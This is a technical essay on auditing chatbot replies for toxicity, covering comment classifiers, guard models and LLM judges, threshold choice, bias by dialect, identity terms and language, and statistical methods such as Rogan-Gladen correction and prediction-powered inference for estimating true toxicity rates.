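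The overall flag covers much more than rude or hateful replies. The violence category, for example, includes any text that depicts death or injury, so an accurate summary of a war novel might be flagged. Insults and threats come under harassment and hate, each of which has a separate subcategory for threats. An audit of toxicity should usually rely on these four categories. Even they don't match Perspective's definition, because harassment doesn't include swearing that isn't aimed at anyone.

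OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a classifier trained on expert labels, synthetic text and real traffic with identifying details removed. OpenAI tested how well the classifier's scores rank texts that belong to a category above texts that don't, using a measure on which 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.832 for harassment and 0.790 for hate, but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of the gap may come from how few threats the test contained, since rare categories tend to do worse on this measure, but threats are among the replies an auditor would least want to miss.

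OpenAI dated this information sheet June 2026, but the classifier and its test results are from September 2024. The current guide shows developers how to run moderation on replies from GPT-6.2 Astra, a much newer model. The published figures don't measure how well the classifier handles that model's writing.

### Guard models

Training fixes a comment classifier's definition of toxicity, whereas guard models take at least part of the definition as input. Llama Guard, which Meta introduced in 2023, takes a written list of forbidden categories, a user's message to the chatbot and, optionally, the chatbot's reply. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories the text violates. According to *Opir* (2026), a paper on a rival classifier, Meta made the original version by fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 on examples sorted into six categories.

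Google's ShieldGemma applies a similar approach to its Gemma models. Several newer guards are now available, and *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, compares their features:

| Guard model | Year | Size (billions of parameters) | Explains its verdicts | Takes the user's own categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | 2 or 9 | No | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 | No | No |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 | No | No |
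| NemotronGuard | 2025 | 8 | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 0.6 or 8 | Yes | Yes |

The "no" for Llama Guard in the last column is debatable. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes its list of categories as swappable, and Hartmann and colleagues also say the user supplies the definition. A user can paste any list into Llama Guard's instructions, but Meta trained it on particular categories, and it may not apply unfamiliar ones reliably. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to apply the user's own policies.

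The standard lists that guard models use cover a wide range of hazards, so the share of replies that a guard calls unsafe is not a toxicity rate. Two guards with different lists can also disagree without either making a mistake. For this reason, *Distillation Recipe* declines to score several guards against its own classifier. An auditor needs a policy specific to toxicity, such as "The reply must not insult, demean or threaten the user or anyone else", and should publish it with the result.

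### LLM judges

Auditors can also put the policy into the prompt of an ordinary language model. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* to study posts about romance video games. They compared several prompts and chose one that gave five examples and asked the model to reason about each post before labelling it. The model could also name the words that made a post toxic, which makes its decisions easier for a person to check.

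In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) measured toxicity less directly, using Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They showed the model an exchange between two speakers and asked whether it was safe to write the next turn. They compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", and counted the exchange as toxic if "no" had a probability of at least 0.5. This method gives a score and a threshold much like Perspective's.

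A guard model may be little better than a judge. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared gpt-oss-safeguard with the ordinary model OpenAI built it from, prompted as a judge. Across eight test sets, the guard averaged 0.82, where 1 is perfect, and the ordinary model 0.83. Results varied widely between sets, with the guard ahead by 0.98 to 0.86 on one and behind by 0.57 to 0.66 on another. An auditor would therefore have to test both on replies from the product being audited.

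### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw describes a Perspective score as the likelihood that a reader would see the comment as toxic, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that a reply is 70 percent toxic or that it is severely toxic. A mild insult that nearly everyone recognises should therefore score higher than a veiled death threat that only half of readers notice. The documentation for Discourse, a program for running forums, gives the example of an affectionate message to a friend, "love you man" with a swear word in the middle. Perspective's standard score would lead to a flag, but its separate score for severe toxicity would not.

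The score isn't a reliable likelihood either. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. In most chatbots' replies toxicity is far rarer, and this changes what a score implies. If a score *s* is an accurate probability on the balanced set, and a share *p* of the chatbot's replies is toxic, then

odds that the reply is toxic = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

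One percent of the writing chatbot's replies are toxic. For a reply that scores exactly 0.7, the odds of being toxic are (0.7/0.3) × (0.01/0.99), or about 0.024, which is a probability of 2.3 percent. The probability is 8 percent at a score of 0.9 and reaches 50 percent only at 0.99. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation assumes that toxic and harmless replies resemble the toxic and harmless comments in Jigsaw's set, which is doubtful. Replies above a threshold of 0.7 are also more likely to be toxic, on average, than a reply that scores exactly 0.7, because many of them score much higher.

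Readers also disagree about what is toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had suffered harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic, so the share of readers that a score is meant to predict depends on which readers are asked.

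Users of Perspective have set very different thresholds. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the usual range in research. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most of its users, including the *New York Times*, chose between 0.7 and 0.9 (*How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*). Zhang's team found that 0.28 worked best on their game posts from the Chinese site Weibo and 0.20 on those from Reddit.

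The effect on an audit can be large. In an invented example, an auditor scores 10,000 replies from the writing chatbot and 10,000 from a rival.

| Threshold | Writing chatbot | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 420 flags (4.20%) | 200 flags (2.00%) |
| 0.7 | 179 flags (1.79%) | 140 flags (1.40%) |
| 0.9 | 46 flags (0.46%) | 80 flags (0.80%) |

The writing chatbot's flag rate is above the promised limit of 1.5 percent at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, and far below it at 0.9. How it compares with the rival also changes with the threshold, because it has many borderline replies, such as the remark about the poem at 0.84, while the rival has fewer borderline replies but more that score very high. A company that picked the threshold after seeing this table could choose the result it wanted. Once the scores exist, publishing the rate at several thresholds takes little extra work and would show readers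 whether the conclusion depends on the threshold.

Other tools have the same difficulty. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence that a text belongs to a category, and warns that rules based on them may need recalibrating when it upgrades the model. A guard model that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" still has a cut-off between the two, but the user may not be able to see or change it.

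### Identity terms and dialect

Some errors are more troublesome than a badly chosen threshold because they affect particular kinds of reply. In a presentation about Perspective, Jigsaw gave the example of a naively trained model that scored the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82.

The cause was the training data. People often use words such as "gay" in abusive comments, and if the training set contains too few ordinary uses, a classifier will treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Rieder and Skop describe how Jigsaw addressed this by listing 51 identity terms and adding text from Wikipedia articles that contained them, labelled as non-toxic, until the terms were no more closely associated with toxicity than the rest of the data. OpenAI tried something similar with artificial sentences, filling templates such as "[subject] is selfish" either with a group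 of people, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as a "black blanket", which made it harmless.

Both companies report improvements, but such remedies work best for the words and sentence patterns that someone has thought to include. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. They found that the services still frequently relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech and flagged too much harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

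Perspective also tends to give higher scores to comments in African-American English than to other comments. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) cite this finding in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, along with another that Perspective was more likely to score non-toxic tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. A likely reason for the drag queens' scores is their use of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves as jokes or signs of affection. Someone who sees only the words, and not who wrote them, can easily mistake them for abuse.

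Goyal's team at Google and Jigsaw tested whether raters' identity affects how they label comments. They had three groups of Americans label the same comments. One group was African American, one was LGBTQ, and one was neither. The groups' labels differed significantly on comments about identity, and classifiers trained on those labels would reproduce the differences. The raters are therefore a plausible but unproven cause of Perspective's bias. Because Jigsaw never documented who its raters were, outsiders can measure the bias but can't tell whether it came from the raters, their instructions or the comments they saw.

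These errors could mislead an auditor about how a chatbot treats different users. If the chatbot adapts to how people write, as Grok did on X, its replies to speakers of African-American English may get higher toxicity scores even when they are friendly. The audit would then seem to show that the chatbot is ruder to Black users.

### Coded hate, quotation and counterspeech

All five services in *Lost in Moderation* also missed too much implicit hate speech, which uses coded language or relies on the reader's background knowledge. Grok's remark about Hitler is an example. People can exploit this weakness to avoid moderation. Nogara's team cites an experiment in which adding well-known codes to antisemitic messages substantially lowered their Perspective scores. A chatbot can cause the same problem without trying to evade the auditor's classifier, because it can pick up coded language from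 its training data or from a user.

Classifiers make the opposite mistake when a reply contains hateful words but isn't hateful. Counterspeech, which argues against hate, often has to repeat some of it. A chatbot might answer, "Calling refugees vermin is dehumanising, and I won't write a speech that does it." According to OpenAI's guide, even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Chatbots also routinely quote, translate, summarise and proofread other people's words, which most forum commenters don't. A chatbot that explains why a slur is hurtful could therefore get a higher toxicity rate than one that just says, "I can't help with that."

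Classifiers that receive only the reply misjudge some replies because they lack context. They can't check whether the chatbot is quoting the user, or detect that "I agree with you!" was the answer to a racist message. Adding context wouldn't necessarily lower the overall toxicity rate. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged a higher proportion of samples toxic when they could see the context. The false negatives that context reveals may therefore outnumber the false positives it removes.

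### Uneven languages

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A chatbot could use the Hindi word without being flagged at any of the usual thresholds. A shortage of Hindi training data is an obvious possible cause, and Rieder and Skop raise the same possibility for other languages that Jigsaw added after English. But Jigsaw hasn't published enough to confirm it.

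German has the opposite problem, because Perspective scores it as more toxic than the same text in English. Nogara's team scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, then machine-translated them into English and scored the translations. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. To check whether translation was softening insults, the team repeated the test on Italian tweets, whose scores hardly changed. Moderators using Perspective would have removed, on average, four times as many tweets in the original German as in translation.

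The team couldn't find the cause. Neither letters such as "ä" and "ß" nor particular words explained the high German scores. However, a few scores, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10 percent of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, while scores in other languages were spread smoothly. This suggests a fault in Perspective rather than greater toxicity in the German tweets.

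If an auditor used Perspective to compare a chatbot's replies in German, Hindi and English, the differences in scores would mostly reflect how Perspective handles each language. The simplest safeguard is to have fluent speakers label a sample in each language and to set a separate threshold for each. Separate thresholds can correct for scores that are consistently too high or too low, but not for a classifier that can't tell toxic from harmless text in a language. Zhang's team tested COLD, a classifier trained on Chinese, on English Reddit posts. It correctly identified none of the toxic posts, and changing the threshold probably wouldn't fix that.

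### Long replies

Perspective's limit of 501 characters mattered little for short comments, such as the 5-to-20-word ones that Si's team took from forums, but chatbots write much more. In English, 501 characters is roughly 85 words, so if the writing chatbot gives 400 words of feedback on a story, the score depends only on about the first fifth. Feedback often begins with something kind, and if the chatbot praises the title but calls the author an idiot in the fourth paragraph, the insult doesn't affect the score.

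An auditor can avoid the length limit by scoring each sentence of a reply separately, but must then decide how to combine the scores. Averaging them would hide one insult among twenty polite sentences. Taking the highest score would catch the insult, but would also make false alarms more likely in long replies. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless sentences, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false flag in a harmless reply of 20 sentences is then 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Scored this way, a chatbot that writes long replies would look much more toxic than one that writes short replies, even if neither ever wrote anything rude.

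Splitting also removes context from the rest of the reply. "You are worthless" is abuse on its own, but it may be a line of dialogue in a story or a belief that the chatbot is trying to talk someone out of. Guard models and LLM judges can usually take the whole reply at once, so they are better suited to long replies.

### Tests on conversations with chatbots

Most published accuracy figures for toxicity classifiers come from tests on comments that people wrote to each other. ToxicChat, a 2023 dataset of messages that real users sent to the chatbot Vicuna, showed that classifiers trained on social media did poorly on such conversations. Those tests used the users' messages, but auditors need to know how well a classifier works on the chatbot's replies.

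Cheruvu's team came closer to this. They collected 12,000 offensive exchanges from Reddit and from conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, and 12,000 harmless ones from friendly small talk between paid volunteers. They then tested Perspective (with a threshold of 0.5), an older text-only version of OpenAI's service, and Llama 2 Chat as a judge. The last column of this table applies their results to a more realistic case, 10,000 replies of which 100 are toxic.

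| Classifier | Toxic exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Expected flags in 10,000 replies, 100 of them toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 52.1% | 0.39% | 91 |
| OpenAI, older version | 55.3% | 0.48% | 103 |
| Llama 2 Chat (13 billion parameters) | 85.8% | 2.05% | 289 |

The commercial services missed nearly half of the toxic exchanges but raised very few false alarms. The judge caught far more, and Cheruvu and colleagues reasonably conclude that it was the better classifier for finding toxic examples in training data. It could be much worse for estimating how often replies are toxic. If only 1 percent of replies were toxic, its false alarms would outnumber its correct flags by more than two to one, and its raw flag rate would be almost three times the true rate. Perspective and OpenAI would flag nearly the right number of replies, but only because their misses and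 false alarms happen to cancel out at this prevalence.

About 99 percent of the commercial services' flags were correct in the test, where half of the exchanges were toxic. In the last column, only a little over half of their flags would be correct. Even that may be optimistic, because real chatbots also discuss crimes, translate insults and write villains' dialogue, and these replies are harder to recognise as harmless than friendly small talk about hobbies.

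The services also missed different kinds of harm. In a second test, on subtler harms, OpenAI's classifier caught 84 percent of replies that expressed a biased opinion about a person or group, while Perspective caught 51 percent. Perspective did better on replies that agreed with a toxic message, catching 84 percent to OpenAI's 70 percent. That result is surprising because Perspective can't use context. The team may have sent it the user's message along with the reply, in which case the toxic message alone could have triggered the flag.

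The wording of the prompt strongly affected how many offensive exchanges the judge caught. Cheruvu and colleagues averaged their results over ten versions of the question, and the share caught had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across the versions. A larger Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, caught a lower average share, 73 percent, with a standard deviation of 19 points. An auditor who tried only one wording could have greatly overestimated or underestimated the larger model's performance.

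Zhang's study suggests that newer models haven't removed this problem. It used posts rather than chatbot replies, but it gave four language models the same kind of prompt and compared them with the commercial services. On Reddit, GPT-4o mini caught 78 percent of toxic posts, and 78 percent of its flags were correct. GPT-4o, the larger model from the same company, caught only 10 percent. OpenAI's moderation service caught 6 percent but was still 95 percent accurate overall, because more than 95 percent of the posts were harmless and it flagged almost none of them.

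Perspective caught 39 percent of the toxic Reddit posts, and only a quarter of the posts it flagged were toxic. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Zhang and colleagues could put their definition of toxicity in an LLM judge's prompt but couldn't give it to Perspective. They didn't count swearing or angry criticism of a game as toxic unless it also insulted, threatened or harassed a person, group or character. The result still matters to auditors because many also want a definition that differs from Jigsaw's.

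### What newer guard models and judges fix

The greatest advantage of newer guard models and judges is probably that they can follow a stated definition. An auditor can specify that quotation doesn't count, that a reclaimed slur is acceptable between friends, or that agreement with a hateful message is toxic. These tools can also take the user's message as input, so they at least have the information such rules require. Some also cover more languages. PolyGuard's training data contains 1.9 million examples in 17 languages, and *Opir* cites a reported average improvement of 5.5 percent over other open models on multilingual tests.

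A language model used as a judge can misjudge a reply even when it has the right information, because it may have learned the same associations with dialects and identity terms as a comment classifier. Instructing it to ignore them may not be enough. Auditors can check this by changing only the dialect or the group named in a reply and seeing whether the verdict changes. The judge's explanation can help a person find mistakes, but it can sound sensible even when the verdict is wrong.

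Hartmann and colleagues object that a written policy lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and that people track prompts no more carefully than they tracked models. They advise auditors to use models with downloadable weights and fixed versions, and to publish a judge's prompt and settings. Doing both lets others repeat the measurement, which Perspective's unannounced retraining made difficult. The problem of repeating measurements has more to do with auditors' habits than with the tools.

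Hartmann and colleagues also caution that the greater criticism of Perspective does not mean it was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published its training data, model descriptions and some of its failures, while critics have had much less information about other tools. Newer tools may have equally serious faults that nobody has found yet.

Guard models are also expensive to run. The *Distillation Recipe* paper reports that most current ones have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need a graphics processor to run at a useful speed, since each verdict can take seconds on an ordinary processor. At two seconds per reply, a single machine would need about 23 days to classify a million replies. An auditor with a small budget might therefore run a cheaper classifier on every reply, then have the guard model or a human reader check a sample of the replies it flagged and a sample of those it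 didn't.

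## From flagged replies to an estimated rate

Once people have read some of the flagged and unflagged replies, an auditor can estimate how often the classifier is wrong and correct the flag rate. *ShareChat* and *@GROKSET* report uncorrected flag rates.

### The correction formula

Flags come from toxic replies that the classifier catches and from harmless replies that it gets wrong. The toxic replies it catches make up a share of all replies equal to sensitivity × prevalence. The classifier wrongly flags a share 1 − specificity of the harmless replies, and harmless replies are 1 − prevalence of the total. Adding the two gives

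flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

The auditor knows the flag rate and wants the prevalence. Collecting the terms that contain it gives

flag rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence + (1 − specificity),

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear even if no replies were toxic. The denominator is the average number of extra flags when a toxic reply replaces a harmless one. For the writing chatbot, with a flag rate of 1.79 percent, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the estimate is 0.0079 / 0.79, or 1 percent, which is the true rate. The formula divides by zero if sensitivity and specificity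 add up to 1, because the classifier then flags toxic and harmless replies equally often and its flags carry no information about toxicity.

Corrections of this kind can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8 percent of 2,977 police incident logs. Using human reviews to adjust for the model's mistakes lowered the estimate to 5.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 3.7 to 6.5 percent).

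### Why false positives dominate when toxicity is rare

Suppose the company improves its chatbot until only 0.1 percent of replies are toxic, a tenth of the earlier rate. The auditor runs the same classifier on 100,000 replies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not toxic | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The flag rate is now 1.08 percent, down only 40 percent even though toxicity has fallen by 90 percent. Only about 7 percent of the flags are correct. The formula still gives the true rate, since (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.79 = 0.001.

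That result depends on knowing the specificity almost exactly. If the auditor wrongly believes that it is 0.985, the estimate becomes (0.01079 + 0.985 − 1) / 0.785, or about −0.5 percent, which is impossible. A much bigger mistake about sensitivity has less effect. Taking it to be 0.60 instead of 0.80 only raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.13 percent.

With 999 harmless replies for every toxic one, a change of one percentage point in specificity adds or removes 999 flags in this sample, while the same change in sensitivity adds or removes one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels images and videos every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, a false-positive rate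 of 0.1 percent makes about half of the flags wrong. Pinterest's team therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives, as long as the model still catches enough violations. It normally reports the uncorrected rate, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, the writing chatbot's flag rate needed correcting from the start.

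A raw flag rate can overstate or understate the share of toxic replies. For this classifier, misses and false alarms cancel out when 4.8 percent of replies are toxic, and above that the flag rate is too low.

People would have to label about 38,000 harmless replies to measure a specificity of 99 percent to within 0.1 percentage points. Even then, the remaining uncertainty could shift the estimated prevalence by 0.13 percentage points, which is more than the prevalence itself.

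Auditors often deal with negative estimates by reporting zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made similar points. In a test on 164 pairs, the model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 that were not similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2 percent, so the paper set the estimate to zero whenever the model matched fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 1 to 9 percent. Such a zero means only that the flags were too few to distinguish from false alarms, and the upper end of its confidence interval is more informative.

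### When no toxic reply turns up

An auditor can avoid the classifier's mistakes by having people read a random sample of replies instead. But if the chatbot is rarely toxic, they may find no toxic replies. Even if they read 3,000 replies, judge every one correctly, and find none toxic, the true rate could still be above zero.

If the prevalence is *p* and the replies are independent, the chance that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For 3,000 replies, the bound is 0.0998 percent. The "rule of three" approximates it as 3/*n*. At a rate of about 0.1 percent, which the clean sample can't rule out, a chatbot that writes 100 million replies would produce about 100,000 toxic ones. To bring the bound down to one in a million, people would have to read about 3 million replies without finding a toxic one. *Estimating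 Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, in many cases, harmful outputs that were rare for a seemingly safe model would still occur at the scale of a deployed product.

The value of a clean result depends on the harm rate the auditor is worried about. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used safety benchmark. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent, which makes it very weak evidence for the lower of those two rates. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are adequate for common harms and far too small for very rare ones.

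The calculation also assumes that the replies are independent, but replies from one conversation usually aren't. If the 3,000 replies come from 300 conversations of ten replies each, and a chatbot that turns abusive stays abusive throughout, the auditor has only 300 independent observations. The upper bound is then about 1 percent, ten times higher. Drawing one reply from each of 3,000 conversations would avoid this, although heavy users might still appear many times.

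When a classifier checks the replies, rather than a person, the bound has to allow for the toxic replies it misses. Zero flags in 3,000 replies limits only the share of replies that are both toxic and caught, so the auditor must divide the bound by the classifier's sensitivity. A sensitivity of 80 percent raises the bound from 0.10 to 0.125 percent. Cheruvu's team measured a sensitivity of 52 percent for Perspective, which gives a bound of 0.19 percent, or 190,000 toxic replies in 100 million. The sensitivity is also uncertain: if the 80 percent comes from a test in which the classifier caught 16 of 20 toxic replies, the true figure could be as low as 58 percent, and the bound would be 0.17 percent.

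Zero flags should also make the auditor suspicious. A classifier with a specificity of 99 percent would wrongly flag about 30 of 3,000 harmless replies, and its chance of flagging none is less than one in a trillion. If it flags none, either its specificity on these replies is far higher than the auditor thought, or something has stopped it from flagging.

### A judge that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a case of this in a commercial chatbot that takes food and drink orders. An LLM judge scored each test conversation, and a separate automatic check passed or failed it. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check failed none, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. These were faults in taking orders, not toxicity, such as losing track of a customer's cart or mishandling a request to confirm an order.

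The Rogan-Gladen estimator can't correct a result like this. When the flag rate is zero, the formula's numerator is specificity − 1, which is zero if the specificity is perfect and negative otherwise. Sensitivity appears only in the denominator, so even knowing exactly how much the gate misses would not turn a zero into a positive estimate. The zero-count bound also fails, because it requires dividing by the sensitivity, which is estimated at zero since the gate caught none of the 23 known defects.

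A low but nonzero flag rate is easier to work with. Zhang, Wang and Lei give the example of a gate that fails 10 percent of conversations and has a sensitivity of 0.20. By the formula, the true rate is 50 percent if the specificity is perfect and 33 percent if it is 0.95. They present these figures as an illustration because they had not measured the specificity.

The judge had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these described faults in confirming orders or keeping track of the cart. It could score conversations only on understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. These scores did not affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke one of a few fixed rules.

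A toxicity audit could produce no flags because, for instance, the program that counts them reads the wrong category from a moderation service. A chatbot that already filters its replies with the auditor's classifier would also produce no flags. Adding a few dozen replies known to be toxic to the sample would quickly expose the first problem but not the second, because the classifier would flag the added replies correctly.

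### Confidence intervals from human labels

A corrected rate is uncertain because the auditor has scored only a sample of replies and because people have labelled only some replies to measure the classifier's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the Rogan-Gladen estimate that covers both. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance is approximately

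[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²,

where *f* is the flag rate among *n* scored replies, *p* the estimated prevalence, *s* the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ toxic replies, and *c* the specificity measured on *m*₀ harmless ones. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of the estimate.

Suppose the auditor of the original writing chatbot, with its true rate of 1 percent, has people label another 1,000 replies drawn at random from the same week. They find 10 toxic replies and 990 harmless ones, and the classifier's error rates come out as before. The estimated rate is then 1 percent, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.9 percent. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for about three quarters of the estimate's variance. The company promised a rate of at most 1.5 percent, which falls inside the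 interval, so the auditor can't tell whether it has kept its promise.

The auditor would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the classifier and using only the human labels. If people read 1,000 replies and find ten toxic, the estimate is 1 percent, plus or minus 0.62 percentage points. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the auditor can score unlimited replies and the classifier's sensitivity is 80 percent, the correction is more precise than human labels alone at this prevalence only if the specificity is above about 99.5 percent. They also tested seven LLM judges on a task unrelated to toxicity, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Human labels alone would have given a more precise result than using any of the judges.

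Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the flag rate from the large sample and subtracts the amount by which the classifier over-counted in the labelled sample, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. If the classifier flagged 18 of the 1,000 labelled replies and people found 10 toxic, it over-counted by 0.8 percentage points. Subtracting that from the large sample's flag rate of 1.79 percent gives an estimate of 0.99 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares PPI with the Rogan-Gladen approach.

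A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the classifier only to correct for chance differences between the labelled replies and the large sample. If the labelled replies have a higher flag rate than the large sample, they probably also have a higher share of toxic replies, so PPI++ lowers the human estimate by a fraction of the difference in flag rates. It uses the fraction that makes the interval narrowest, which is close to zero for a poor classifier and about 0.4 in the invented audit.

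Applying the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues to the writing chatbot gives these results:

| Method | Margin with 1,000 human labels | Labels needed for a margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.90 points | 4,950 |
| PPI | ±0.72 points | 2,490 |
| Human labels only | ±0.62 points | 1,520 |
| PPI++ | ±0.51 points | 1,040 |

The company's estimated rate is 1 percent and its limit is 1.5 percent, so it needs a margin below 0.5 points to show that it has kept its promise. With PPI++, people have to label about a third fewer replies than they would without the classifier. This reduction is useful but smaller than auditors might expect from a classifier that labels 99 percent of harmless replies correctly. The margins are approximate because a sample with only ten toxic replies doesn't follow the normal curve closely.

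The ranking of the three corrections holds on real data. Chen and colleagues used LLM judges to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Intervals that ignored the judge's errors looked precise, but in several tests they never contained the true value.

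Rogan-Gladen has an important advantage over PPI and PPI++, which need labels from the same mix of replies as the audit. It still works if the labelled set contains a different share of toxic replies, as long as the classifier's error rates are the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. An auditor can therefore collect toxic examples deliberately, or reuse last month's labels after the toxicity rate has changed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another method, which estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together and lets the auditor set limits on how bad the judge could plausibly be. An auditor who repeats the check until something looks wrong also needs the sequential tests described in the next section.

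Some audits already report this uncertainty. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), which tested 17 language models for authoritarian views, corrected the judges' verdicts with the same formula. It measured uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating the result each time. It redrew both the human-labelled examples and the models' answers. On open-ended answers to questionnaire items, the corrected rate was 52 percent for EuroLLM 9B, with an interval from 33 to 100 percent, and 17 percent for DeepSeek V3.2, with an interval from 7 to 36 percent. These intervals are wide, but they still separate some models from others. For chatbot logs, an auditor should redraw whole conversations rather than single replies, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did with whole papers, so that the interval accounts for the similarity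 between replies in the same conversation.

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. In the study of the ordering chatbot, two people independently checked 80 conversations for defects, and one found 15 and the other 9. They disagreed about eight conversations, and in seven of those, one of them had missed a real defect. If human readers miss toxic replies at a similar rate, every corrected estimate will be too low, even if its interval is narrow. Having two people read each reply and settle their disagreements would help, but it would double the reading.

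### Choosing which replies people read

A random sample of 1,000 replies from the writing chatbot contains about ten toxic ones, so reviewers spend nearly all their time reading harmless text. The auditor can use the classifier's scores to choose a more useful sample.

In the original sample of 10,000 replies, the classifier flagged 179. People could read all of those, plus 821 drawn at random from the 9,821 it didn't flag, which again makes 1,000. They would find 80 toxic replies among the flagged ones. Each randomly drawn reply represents about 12 unflagged replies, so if 2 of the 821 are toxic, the estimate is 80 + 2 × 12 = 104 toxic replies, or 1.04 percent. The margin of error is about 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.51 for PPI++ on a random sample.

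This estimate needs no assumption about the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier were useless, the flagged replies would contain few toxic ones and the interval would be wider, but the estimate would still be right on average, because the auditor knows each reply's chance of being read. The estimate is sensitive to the few toxic replies the auditor finds among the unflagged ones. Finding none would give 0.80 percent, and finding four would give 1.28 percent. With so few, the margin of 0.35 points is too narrow, and a more exact calculation would not rule out a rate above 1.5 percent.

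Weighting the sample by score reduces this problem. A reply that scores 0.65 is more likely to be a missed insult than one that scores 0.02, so people should read a larger share of the high-scoring unflagged replies. Pinterest's system, for example, gives each item a chance of selection that rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. It then divides each selected item's contribution by that chance so that risky items don't count too much. For the same number of labels, its samples for three policy areas contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

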